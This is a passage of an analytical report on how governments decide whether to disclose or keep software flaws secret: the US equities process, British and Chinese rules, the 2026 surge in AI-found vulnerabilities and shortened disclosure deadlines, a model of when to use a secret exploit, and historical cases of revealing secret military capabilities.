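Later that month Daniel published nine questions that officials ask about a flaw. Some concern the danger of keeping the flaw secret: how widely Americans use the product, how much harm an enemy could do, whether the government would notice someone else exploiting the flaw, how likely others are to find it, and whether anyone can patch it. Others concern the benefit, such as how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. Another is whether agencies could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Daniel did not say how much weight each question gets, and he said there were no hard and fast rules.

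Answering several of these questions means estimating persistence and stealth. The questions about harm to Americans fall outside Axelrod and Iliev's formula, which includes only the owner's losses.

Daniel had by then put the NSC in charge and given the Department of Homeland Security a larger role. One former official told Reuters in 2015 that the department was often the most vigorous "dove", arguing for disclosure before others found the same flaw. But a serving official said the proportion of serious flaws disclosed had not changed much. Either those arguing for disclosure had little influence, or the NSA had already been disclosing most of what it found.

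### The 2017 charter

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) made the procedure public. The charter gives priority to disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, but not badly configured equipment or products that their makers designed without security features.

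An agency that learns of a qualifying flaw sends a description to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret ("restricting" it). The NSA has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to declare an interest and agree with or object to the recommendation. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement themselves, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if necessary.

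Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force), the CIA, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. If they cannot reach consensus, they vote, and an agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council.

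The charter lists four groups of considerations. Defensive ones cover who uses the product, how easily an attacker could find and use the flaw, how much damage would follow, and whether users would install a patch. Operational ones cover the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and criminal investigations, and whether agencies have alternatives. The other two groups cover the risks to the government's relations with industry and with other countries.

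If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the submitting agency should tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the board decides to withhold it, the board reconsiders every year until someone discloses or patches the flaw. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a flaw it has withheld, the board has one business day to reconsider, according to Zero Day.

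### One flaw before the board

Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in a program that people use to connect to their office network from home. The flaw lets an outsider in without a password. An American company makes the program, and its customers include hospitals, regional banks, several allied governments and the agency that buys missile parts for a hostile state. The NSA recommends restriction because it has no other source inside that agency.

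Homeland Security objects to keeping the flaw secret because the hospitals depend on the program, an intrusion would look like an ordinary login, and the maker could fix the flaw with a small update. Treasury makes the same case for the banks. Commerce argues that foreign customers would abandon the company if they learned that the US government had known about the flaw, and State worries about the allies whose ministries are exposed. The CIA and Cyber Command support the NSA. Justice could argue either way, since the FBI might use the flaw against criminals but also investigates attacks on hospitals.

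The case for disclosure depends on how likely someone else is to find and use the flaw, as some invented figures show. Suppose that an attack by someone else who found the flaw would do $2 billion of damage, and that disclosure would lead to $50 million of damage to users who were slow to install the patch. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone else finds and uses the flaw, secrecy brings an expected loss of $200 million in the first year. The intelligence would have to be worth more than the difference, $150 million, to justify secrecy. If the chance is 25 per cent, it would have to be worth more than $450 million. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected loss from secrecy is $40 million, which is less than the loss from disclosure, so the flaw would be worth keeping secret even if the intelligence were worth nothing.

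No agency knows these numbers with any precision. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who now runs the firm Luta Security, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for the risk. Even Microsoft can struggle to estimate it, because other companies build its code into medical devices, bank machines and other products without its knowledge. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret can therefore choose a low estimate, and its opponents a high one, without either being obviously wrong.

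This flaw is a strong candidate for disclosure because so many Americans use the software and the repair is easy. If most of the customers were in the hostile state, the NSA would have the better argument for keeping it secret. The board can also compromise by warning only selected users, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, or telling the maker by unspecified "indirect means". A selective warning protects hospitals sooner, but any recipient could leak it.

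### What the numbers leave out

In 2015 the NSA claimed that it had historically released more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that makers had already fixed and flaws the agency held back. The NSA did not say how many flaws there were, how serious they were, or when it disclosed them. A former White House official told Reuters it was reasonable to assume that the NSA had already used many of the 91 per cent to gather intelligence. If so, the agency could count a flaw as disclosed even after using it for years, as it did with the flaw behind EternalBlue before reporting it.

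The first official count came much later. A law passed in 2019 requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to send Congress a yearly classified report, with a public appendix giving the number of flaws disclosed and the number known to be patched. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsidered from earlier years. ODNI could not report how many had been patched because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

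The appendix does not say how many flaws the government kept, but the ten reconsidered cases allow a rough estimate. If 2023 was a typical year and the stock of secret flaws stayed the same size, the government must have kept at least ten new flaws to replace the ten that left. It would then have disclosed 29 of at least 39 new flaws at first review, or at most 74 per cent. That is compatible with the NSA's claim if the 91 per cent includes flaws that it disclosed after years of use. But 2023 may have been unusual, and the NSA's figure covers only its own review.

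The total stock is probably smaller than many people assume. In 2016 Healey said he had expected to find hundreds of flaws in the NSA's collection, but his research pointed to dozens (Fortune (2016)). He had only moderate confidence in the estimate, which he based on interviews, public documents and budgets. A few dozen flaws can still expose many people, since one flaw in Windows was enough for WannaCry.

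No appendix after the 2023 one appears to be public. ODNI was also supposed to produce appendices for the years back to 2018, but it had released none of those when Zero Day reported on the 2023 figures. FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 3316a* shows that the director can skip a report if Congress has already received the same information in the VEP's own annual report. Congress may therefore know more than the public, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 appendix, said even the classified reports were not enough for proper oversight.

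### Criticisms and replies

The exemptions are the most serious weakness. Agencies do not have to submit a flaw to review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a similar promise. A seller asks for such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exempt flaws are among those that others are most likely to have already. Defenders of the exemptions can reply that sellers and allies would otherwise offer their flaws elsewhere, and Americans would be no safer. Agencies must report exempt flaws to the board's chair, and the classified report to Congress must include a count of them by category, but an agency can still avoid a debate about disclosure by agreeing to a seller's terms.

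Only the duty to report is statutory. A president can change everything else, although the administration must notify the intelligence committees of a change. In 2017, some members of Congress proposed a bill to put the whole process into law, but it did not pass. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it. The argument for keeping the process flexible is that Congress would find it hard to write a rule for decisions that depend so heavily on secret facts. Congress could still set the membership, the deadlines and the presumption in favour of disclosure without deciding individual cases.

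Critics also object that the NSA runs the secretariat although it is one of the main users of flaws, and that nobody on the board represents the public. The secretariat does not decide cases, however, and the NSA has the technical staff to assess them. Under the charter, an NSC official directs the process, and departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security have reasons to speak for software users. But outsiders cannot check how well they do so. As Wyden's aide pointed out, the public does not know how often agencies disagree, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many cases are appealed.

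Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the 2017 charter, defended keeping some flaws secret as a way to act against highly capable opponents who might otherwise go undetected (National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017)). Most critics of the VEP accept this argument but object to the secrecy and exemptions in the process. Healey himself called the VEP a good process for a critical function, even after the first Shadow Brokers leak.

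### Britain and China

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and if it cannot agree to disclose, the case goes to a board of officials. The most difficult cases go to a committee under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British computers. As in the United States, officials start by presuming that a flaw should be disclosed, and they review each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

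The defensive side chairs the British process, but it belongs to the same agency as the offensive side, so the process has fewer independent voices than the American board. However, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the British process from outside, a role that doesn't exist in the American VEP. GCHQ exempts some flaws from the process, including those that an ally has already reviewed and those in products that their makers no longer support.

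China's rule covers flaws found by people outside the government. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report any flaw in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule also encourages independent researchers to report flaws, and it bars them from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. The authorities can justify the rule as a way to get flaws fixed. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, whose staff had found a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j and told its developers without promptly telling the ministry.

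Few makers can write and distribute a patch within 48 hours, so Chinese officials usually learn of a flaw while it is still usable. The ministry shares reports with other state bodies, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers. This is an inference from timing, because nobody outside China can trace a particular attack to a particular report. The rule still gives the state a supply of flaws that it neither found nor bought, whereas the American and British processes were designed mainly for flaws the government already had.

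### AI and the flood of flaws

Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that AI is about to produce so many flaws that the United States must change how it decides which to keep for offensive use. Daniel's view carries some weight because he used to run the process he wants to change. The charter's procedure suits a small number of flaws. Ten agencies examine each one separately, and they disclosed 39 in 2023. In August 2026 alone, researchers and companies publicly disclosed 10,740 flaws, twice as many as in January (Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026)).

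If the government's own discoveries grew at anything like that rate, a board that meets monthly could not debate them all. It could let agencies disclose routine flaws without review and consider only those that an agency asks to keep secret. The agency that wants secrecy would then have to argue for it, but agencies would also choose which cases the board sees. Alternatively, the board could decide by category, for instance by always disclosing flaws in hospital equipment, but agencies would then lose the occasional flaw that was worth an exception.

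The government has so far concentrated on the defensive side. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The clearinghouse, in which participation is voluntary, is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches.

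The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, began work in July. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. It works with VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's platform for reporting flaws to software makers. CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, already used VINCE. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA described Gold Eagle as software that takes in reports from AI tools, checks them and removes duplicates.

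Specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that it could do this at the necessary scale. Most researchers will continue to report flaws directly to whoever maintains the software. Moussouris warned that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. Others questioned why the Treasury should lead when CISA has the experience and Congress gave CISA the job. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, thought the government didn't need to step in at all, since private companies were coordinating repairs well.

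Fixing flaws is also now harder than finding them. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris writes that only 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws reported by the AI company Anthropic had been patched. A clearinghouse can send developers a better-ordered list, but someone still has to write, test and install each repair. She still thinks well-checked reports could really help, especially for volunteers who maintain free software. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, sees more value in having the government tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them.

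Moussouris also warns that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for spies and criminals, who could steal in one place what they would otherwise have to find across many organisations. The NSA had strong reasons to guard its exploits and still lost them. This problem is harder to solve by adding staff, but the shortage of analysts does make it worse, because the risk grows the longer flaws stay in the system.

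### Could a flaw reported to Gold Eagle reach the NSA's hackers?

The published documents do not settle this question. The order gives the clearinghouse only defensive tasks, but the Treasury must consult the NSA director, who is responsible for both defence and espionage, when forming it. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the director as a member. Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions the VEP or prohibits offensive use of what companies report. A standard clause in the order also leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact.

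The VEP's rules also don't clearly exclude such reports. The original policy, which the U.S. government (2015) released after a lawsuit, referred to flaws that private companies had disclosed to the government before the flaws entered the process. The 2017 charter's stated purpose is the disclosure of flaws that the government discovers itself, but it applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which is broad enough to include a company's report. Read literally, the rules would allow an agency to submit a Gold Eagle report to the board and recommend restriction.

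An agency would gain little by keeping such a flaw secret for years, because the company that reported it already knows about it and can normally tell the maker. The more realistic concern is that the NSA could use the flaw against foreign targets while the maker is still working on a patch. The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement leaves open how long findings will stay within the programme, who will see them, and whether participants may tell outsiders. Longer confidentiality would better protect users from criminals but would also give any offensive agency with access more time to use the flaws.

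There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the concern is older than Gold Eagle. In 2015 Denelle Dixon-Thayer, the chief legal officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Reuters that officials could use what they learned from companies to launch attacks instead of helping defenders. The government could respond by promising in writing to use the information only for defence. CISA's model policy for federal agencies already includes such a promise for reports about flaws in the agencies' own systems.

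Such a promise would matter to Gold Eagle's success as well as to its critics, because companies can decline to take part. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the system depends on companies trusting it enough to share their findings. Companies also had a legal reason for caution, because the 2015 law that protects them from liability when they share such information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 (Mondaq).

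The NSA may not need Gold Eagle's reports to learn about these flaws. A separate part of the order lets AI developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The terms of access may restrict what agencies do with a model, but if they allow the NSA to search for flaws, it could find some of the same ones itself. The VEP was created to handle flaws of that kind.

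## How long does a flaw stay secret, and has AI shortened the time?

A government's case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it. In 2017, when finding serious flaws still took skilled people, two groups of researchers tried to measure how soon that happens and got very different answers.

### Two estimates from 2017

Ablon's RAND study examined just over 200 exploits from a private group that developed them and kept them secret. On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after it was discovered. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. They counted flaws that two people had reported independently, and estimated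 that a second person discovers 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year.

The estimates differ mainly because they come from different samples. Exploit developers prefer flaws that they expect to last, and RAND could count a rediscovery only if someone made it public. It would have missed a foreign intelligence service that found one of the flaws and kept quiet, so 5.7 per cent is probably too low. The public records have the opposite bias because they contain only flaws that somebody had already found and reported, usually in software that many people search, and a flaw that one person finds easily is easy for others to find. The estimate of 15 to 20 per cent is therefore probably too high for a government's best exploits.

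Which of these estimates is right can decide whether secrecy is defensible. In the invented example of the office-network program, an attack would do $2 billion of damage and disclosing the flaw would do $50 million. If anyone who rediscovered the flaw would attack, RAND's rate would mean an expected loss of $114 million in the first year. Secrecy would avoid the $50 million of damage from disclosure, so the intelligence would have to be worth more than $64 million to justify it. That threshold would rise to $250 million at a rate of 15 per cent and $350 million at 20 per cent.

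### What AI found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and these partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

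By October, the partners had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to CNA. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, had found 5,500 more. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check the partners' figure or Anthropic's estimate, since the partners were mostly searching their own code.

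The open-source figures are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes them in stages. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's totals as of 22 May, when 1,596 flaws had been reported to the software's maintainers and 97 of them had patches. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled to almost 4,500. About 30,000 more candidates had not yet been checked.

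Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Some of the reports may be wrong, since about two-thirds of those sent by November went to maintainers without an outside check. But outside firms judged 94 per cent of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed to be real, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the lack of patches. In May Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still well within the usual 90 days for a repair. That explanation was weaker by November, when some serious flaws had passed the deadline. Its other explanation, that maintainers were overloaded, has held up better, since some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

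Observed attacks have not risen as fast as the discovery of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's report on it, monthly public disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed that year. Attacks with zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026.

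These figures suggest that most second discoverers do no harm, which would weaken the case against hoarding. However, Google can count only the attacks that someone detects, and flaws disclosed in August had had little time to attract any. Governments also choose flaws that are useful for breaking into computers, so attackers are more likely to want those flaws than average ones. In the same data, such useful flaws are more common among AI's probable discoveries. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found let an attacker run his own programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

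### Shorter deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw normally tell the software's maker in private and publish the details later. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch, and having a deadline encourages it to hurry. For years the usual limit was 90 days. In November 2026, two of the most important flaw finders decided this was too long.

On 13 November, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced shorter deadlines at Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters. The team used to allow 90 days for a repair and then another 30 for users to install it. It now publishes flaws after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduced the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.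 The new limits apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

Both organisations gave rediscovery as a reason. Waiting protects users only while nobody else knows of the flaw. Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because other models can increasingly find what one model finds. At RAND's old rate, a flaw had about a 1 per cent chance of rediscovery during a 90-day wait. If the rate were 10 per cent a month, the chance over 90 days would be 27 per cent, and a 30-day limit would reduce it to 10 per cent.

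Project Zero's other main reason is that AI has made it so quick to work out a flaw from its patch that Silvanovich treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero. The extra 30 days therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy. Fast patch analysis also affects anyone who holds a secret exploit. Once the maker patches the flaw, every competent attacker can soon exploit it too, and all of them, including the original holder, can use it only against people who have not updated.

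Project Zero sets the same deadline for every flaw, on the grounds that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives makers less time for serious flaws. Anthropic's rule seems better suited to the risk, which depends on both the harm and the probability of discovery. That probability is also unlikely to be the same for every flaw, because attackers search hardest where a flaw would be most useful. A single deadline does avoid arguments about severity ratings, an advantage that matters more now that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

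Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose flaws they had not yet fixed, and might lead them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. But Project Zero sends relatively few reports and prepares them carefully, so Anthropic's backlog is probably a better guide to what happens when thousands arrive.

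### Has anyone measured the new rate?

Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but does not say how much. It probably has the data to estimate this, because it records when it found each flaw and learns from maintainers when somebody else had already reported it. It could publish the share of its unpatched flaws that outsiders found within, say, 90 days.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that its programme for rewarding people who find flaws now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Without the total number of reports, this figure cannot show how much more likely it now is that a second person will find a given flaw. If the total also rose 15-fold, the share of duplicates has not changed.

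According to the documentation for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, flaws found with AI tend to come in from several researchers at once, often on the same day. In May 2026, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quoted the project's founder complaining of "enormous duplication" as different people found the same things with the same tools. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes duplication even within one company. Anthropic's total of reported flaws fell between October and November because many turned out to duplicate its other findings.

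Experiments come closer to measuring whether AI has shortened the time. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws in real software that an AI system from AISLE, the researchers' company, had already found. The researchers told each model which files to examine but not what was wrong, and ran it four times. A model succeeded only if it identified the same faulty code, cause, method of attack and effect. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68 per cent. Three cheap models together found 70, at a total cost of $66.

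This result probably overstates how easily a stranger would find the flaws. A real attacker has to choose where to look among thousands of files, and AI had already found every flaw in the test. The test also didn't measure how long rediscovery takes. A smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), tried three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with three attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three of the flaws, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models have appeared since.

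The larger test also showed that some flaws are much easier to find again than others. The typical model found 81 per cent of the flaws in web applications written in JavaScript, but only 31 per cent of those in programs written in C, which included OpenSSL and other basic internet software. Nine of the 45 C flaws were not found by any model. AI may therefore have made the secrecy of many flaws very brief, while leaving some secret for about as long as before. The owner of a flaw can find out which kind he has by running the available models on the same code. If a cheap model finds it in an afternoon, he should assume that others have it or soon will.

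### What faster rediscovery does to the best threshold

No one has published a current rate of rediscovery, but Axelrod and Iliev's model can be used to estimate how much a change would matter. If rediscovery were the only way to lose an unused exploit, RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year would give a persistence, P, of about 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance that the exploit survives twelve months. If AI raised the rate to 10 per cent a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, that chance would fall to about 28 per cent (0.9¹²).

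The table applies these rates to the two dice games described earlier, with one opportunity a year and a discount factor of 0.9. As before, each use halves the advantage's chance of survival. The values are this report's own calculations.

| Rediscovery rate | P | Best threshold, die with payoffs 1 to 6 | Value of the exploit in that game | Best threshold, payoffs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
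| 5.7% a year | 0.94 | 3 | 6.91 | 16 |
| 15% a year | 0.85 | 3 | 6.12 | 16 |
| 20% a year | 0.80 | 3 | 5.77 | 8 |
| 10% a month | 0.28 | 1 | 4.01 | 2 |

With the ordinary die, the disagreement between the two 2017 studies does not affect the owner's timing. He should wait for a 3 if the rate is anywhere from 5.7 to 20 per cent a year. At 10 per cent a month, he should use the exploit at the first opportunity, whatever the stakes, and the same would be true at about 6 per cent a month.

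The change is larger where rare events matter most. An owner who should once have waited for a 16 should now act on a 2. If he kept to his old threshold, he would lose about a sixth of the exploit's value, and the delay would harm the public more than him. For the hypothetical flaw above, if the rediscovery rate were 10 per cent a month and every rediscovery led to an attack, the intelligence would have to be worth about $1.4 billion in the first year to justify secrecy.

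These results depend heavily on how often opportunities come. If the owner could roll the ordinary die every month instead of every year, his best threshold would be 6 at the old rate of rediscovery and 4 at 10 per cent a month. Faster rediscovery would still lower his threshold, but he would have good reason to pass up small gains, since he would probably see several more rolls before he lost the exploit. A spy agency with new targets every week is in this position, unlike a state saving an exploit for a war that may come once in a decade.

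The calculation also counts every rediscovery as a loss, even one that a rival keeps secret, and leaves out all other ways of losing an exploit. If the risk was constant, RAND's average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13 per cent of exploits were lost each year from all causes, which gives a P of about 0.87.

### Replacement and slow patching

An owner might reply that he need not hurry, because AI will find him another flaw if he loses this one. Some evidence suggests that flaws are still plentiful. *X.js* (2026), a study of add-on packages for the Node.js programming system, found that almost half of the security advisories published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that developers had previously patched in the same package. In each year up to 2024, the share was at most 10 per cent. The advisories may concern different code, so they do not show that the earlier repairs failed, but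 fixing one flaw of a given type evidently does not remove the rest.

The model can also include replacement. Suppose rediscovery runs at 10 per cent a month, but an owner who loses an exploit, whether by using it or by waiting, has a 90 per cent chance of finding an equally good one by the next year at no cost. With the ordinary die, his position is then worth about 20 instead of 4. He need not fear losing any particular exploit, so the argument is right that he can safely let an opportunity pass. Yet his best threshold is still 1, because he loses almost nothing by using an exploit and so has no reason to save it.

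The exploits that matter most are less certain to be replaced. A flaw in another program is no help against a target that does not run it, and defenders are searching the most important software with the same tools. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla's report on the 271 flaws, "The zero-days are numbered". Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that human experts could discover but Mythos Preview could not. If that holds for other well-maintained products, replacements will become harder to find in them, even if neglected software continues to supply them. Defenders can also find a flaw before an attacker is ready to use it. Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had built with AI. The attacker had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google's discovery of it may have prevented this.

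Attackers can also use publicly known flaws when their targets are slow to patch. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported in May that a network of hijacked devices was attacking ASUS equipment through a flaw from 2018. It also described attacks on Drupal, a program for running websites, that began two days after its developers issued a patch. Google's researchers think that publicly known flaws account for most of the recent growth in exploitation, possibly because AI helps attackers turn patches and announcements into working exploits.

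The end of secrecy may therefore hardly matter to a criminal who will attack any victim, and AI may even have given him more usable flaws. A state that wants to read one well-defended ministry's files cannot rely on old flaws, because the ministry will probably have patched them. It still needs a flaw that the defenders have not found, and faster rediscovery shortens the useful life of those flaws the most.

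## When does it pay to reveal a secret capability?

The owner of a secret capability who expects it to be exposed soon may gain more by revealing it to a rival than by keeping it hidden. A hidden capability deters nobody and wins no concessions. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), it can even invite an attack, because a rival who does not know about it will overrate his own chances. The Soviet Union took this risk when it failed for some time to disclose Perimetr, its system for launching nuclear retaliation. But a rival who learns of a capability may find a way to counter it.

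### Two conditions for revealing

Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to signal their clandestine capabilities. They were thinking mainly of crises and wars, when losing a military advantage is most dangerous. Green and Long argue that states signal more often in long peacetime rivalries. In their account, a state signals a capability when it may be able to duplicate it, and so would not be left without one, and when it is also uncertain whether the rival can counter it.

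Both conditions fit Axelrod and Iliev's model if revealing a capability counts as using it. Revealing it is then worthwhile when the political gain is at least w(P − S)V. For a hypothetical capability worth 10, with P and w both at 0.9, if the rival would certainly counter it within a year, S is 0 and the loss from revealing it is 8.1. If the chance of that is only one in four, S is 0.675 and the loss falls to about 2. An even chance of replacing a lost capability with an equally good one would halve the loss again.

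In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about it. Green and Long suggest that the disclosure did little harm to American intelligence gathering, because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. By contrast, the United States never disclosed CANOPY WING, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet military command, to the Soviets. It was potentially valuable in a war, and the Soviets could fairly easily have repaired the weaknesses it exploited. Information about the programme comes from East German intelligence sources.

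Baldwin's disclosure of Soviet telegrams in 1927 met neither condition, since Britain had no other source as good and Moscow could adopt one-time pads. But ministers had seen Moscow change its ciphers twice without lasting harm to British codebreaking, so they might well have thought the second condition was met. The conditions are much easier to apply after the rival has responded.

### Hunting Soviet submarines

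Green and Long's main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. The United States kept the hunt's early success secret. According to Holmes (2020, *Article Review 145*), early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to American shores. Later missiles flew further, and the submarines moved to "bastions" near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them.

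By 1986 the US Navy was willing to publish a wartime strategy that included attacking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. It hoped to keep Soviet forces busy guarding them instead of threatening Allied shipping. The Soviets were already building quieter submarines by then, so secrecy could no longer prevent that change.

The change from hiding to signalling fits Green and Long's theory. In 1985 the United States arrested John Walker, who had sold naval secrets to Moscow since the 1960s, so it knew it had less left to protect. But it is hard to say how much the signalling achieved, because the Soviets also had their own reasons for staying near home. Holmes notes that they had long preferred defence, and better missiles allowed them to act on that preference.

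A rival may also copy a capability instead of countering it. In *Correspondence* (2020), Allison and Herzog debate this risk of technological diffusion with Green and Long. The risk complicates the first condition, because a capability that its owner can easily duplicate may be easy for others to duplicate too. How much this matters depends on the capability. The Soviets would have needed years of work and expensive equipment to track submarines as the Americans did, however much they knew about the American methods. Buckeye apparently needed only a recording of one attack to build its version of an NSA tool.

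### Showing what a weapon does but not how

Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, objects that a navy can reveal part of a capability and conceal the rest. It can demonstrate that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of its missile. He adds that secrecy harms military performance, because crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions will use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early French machine gun. The army developed the gun in such secrecy in the 1860s that soldiers had little chance to learn how to use it, and it had little effect on the war with Prussia.

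American stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard to detect by radar, are the best-documented case of partial disclosure. *Aviation Week* reported on stealth research in June 1975. On 22 August 1980 the defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He did not mention that the first stealth fighter, the F-117, was about two years from deployment. The Air Force declared the F-117 operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until 10 November 1988. Twelve days later the Pentagon displayed the B-2 bomber, which had not yet flown.

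Mahnken reports that secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2. Secrecy also kept the F-117 out of the American raid on Libya in 1986, because the defense secretary was reluctant to reveal the plane.

The United States had unusually good reason to think partial disclosure was safe. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985, and a 1985 US intelligence estimate predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years. According to Green and Long, the Americans also fed the Soviets false technical information. The Soviets could learn that stealth worked without learning enough to defeat it, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

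American strategists also wanted Moscow to spend money on air defence that it might otherwise have spent on offensive weapons. Mahnken says the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service. The unveiling in 1988 came too late to have started that growth, but Brown's announcement might have contributed to it. The Soviets had long spent heavily on air defence, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

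Domestic politics and the budget affected the timing as well as strategy. President Carter's administration had cancelled the B-1 bomber and faced criticism for it in an election year, which helps explain Brown's announcement. The programme would also soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, waited until just after the 1988 election to show the aircraft.

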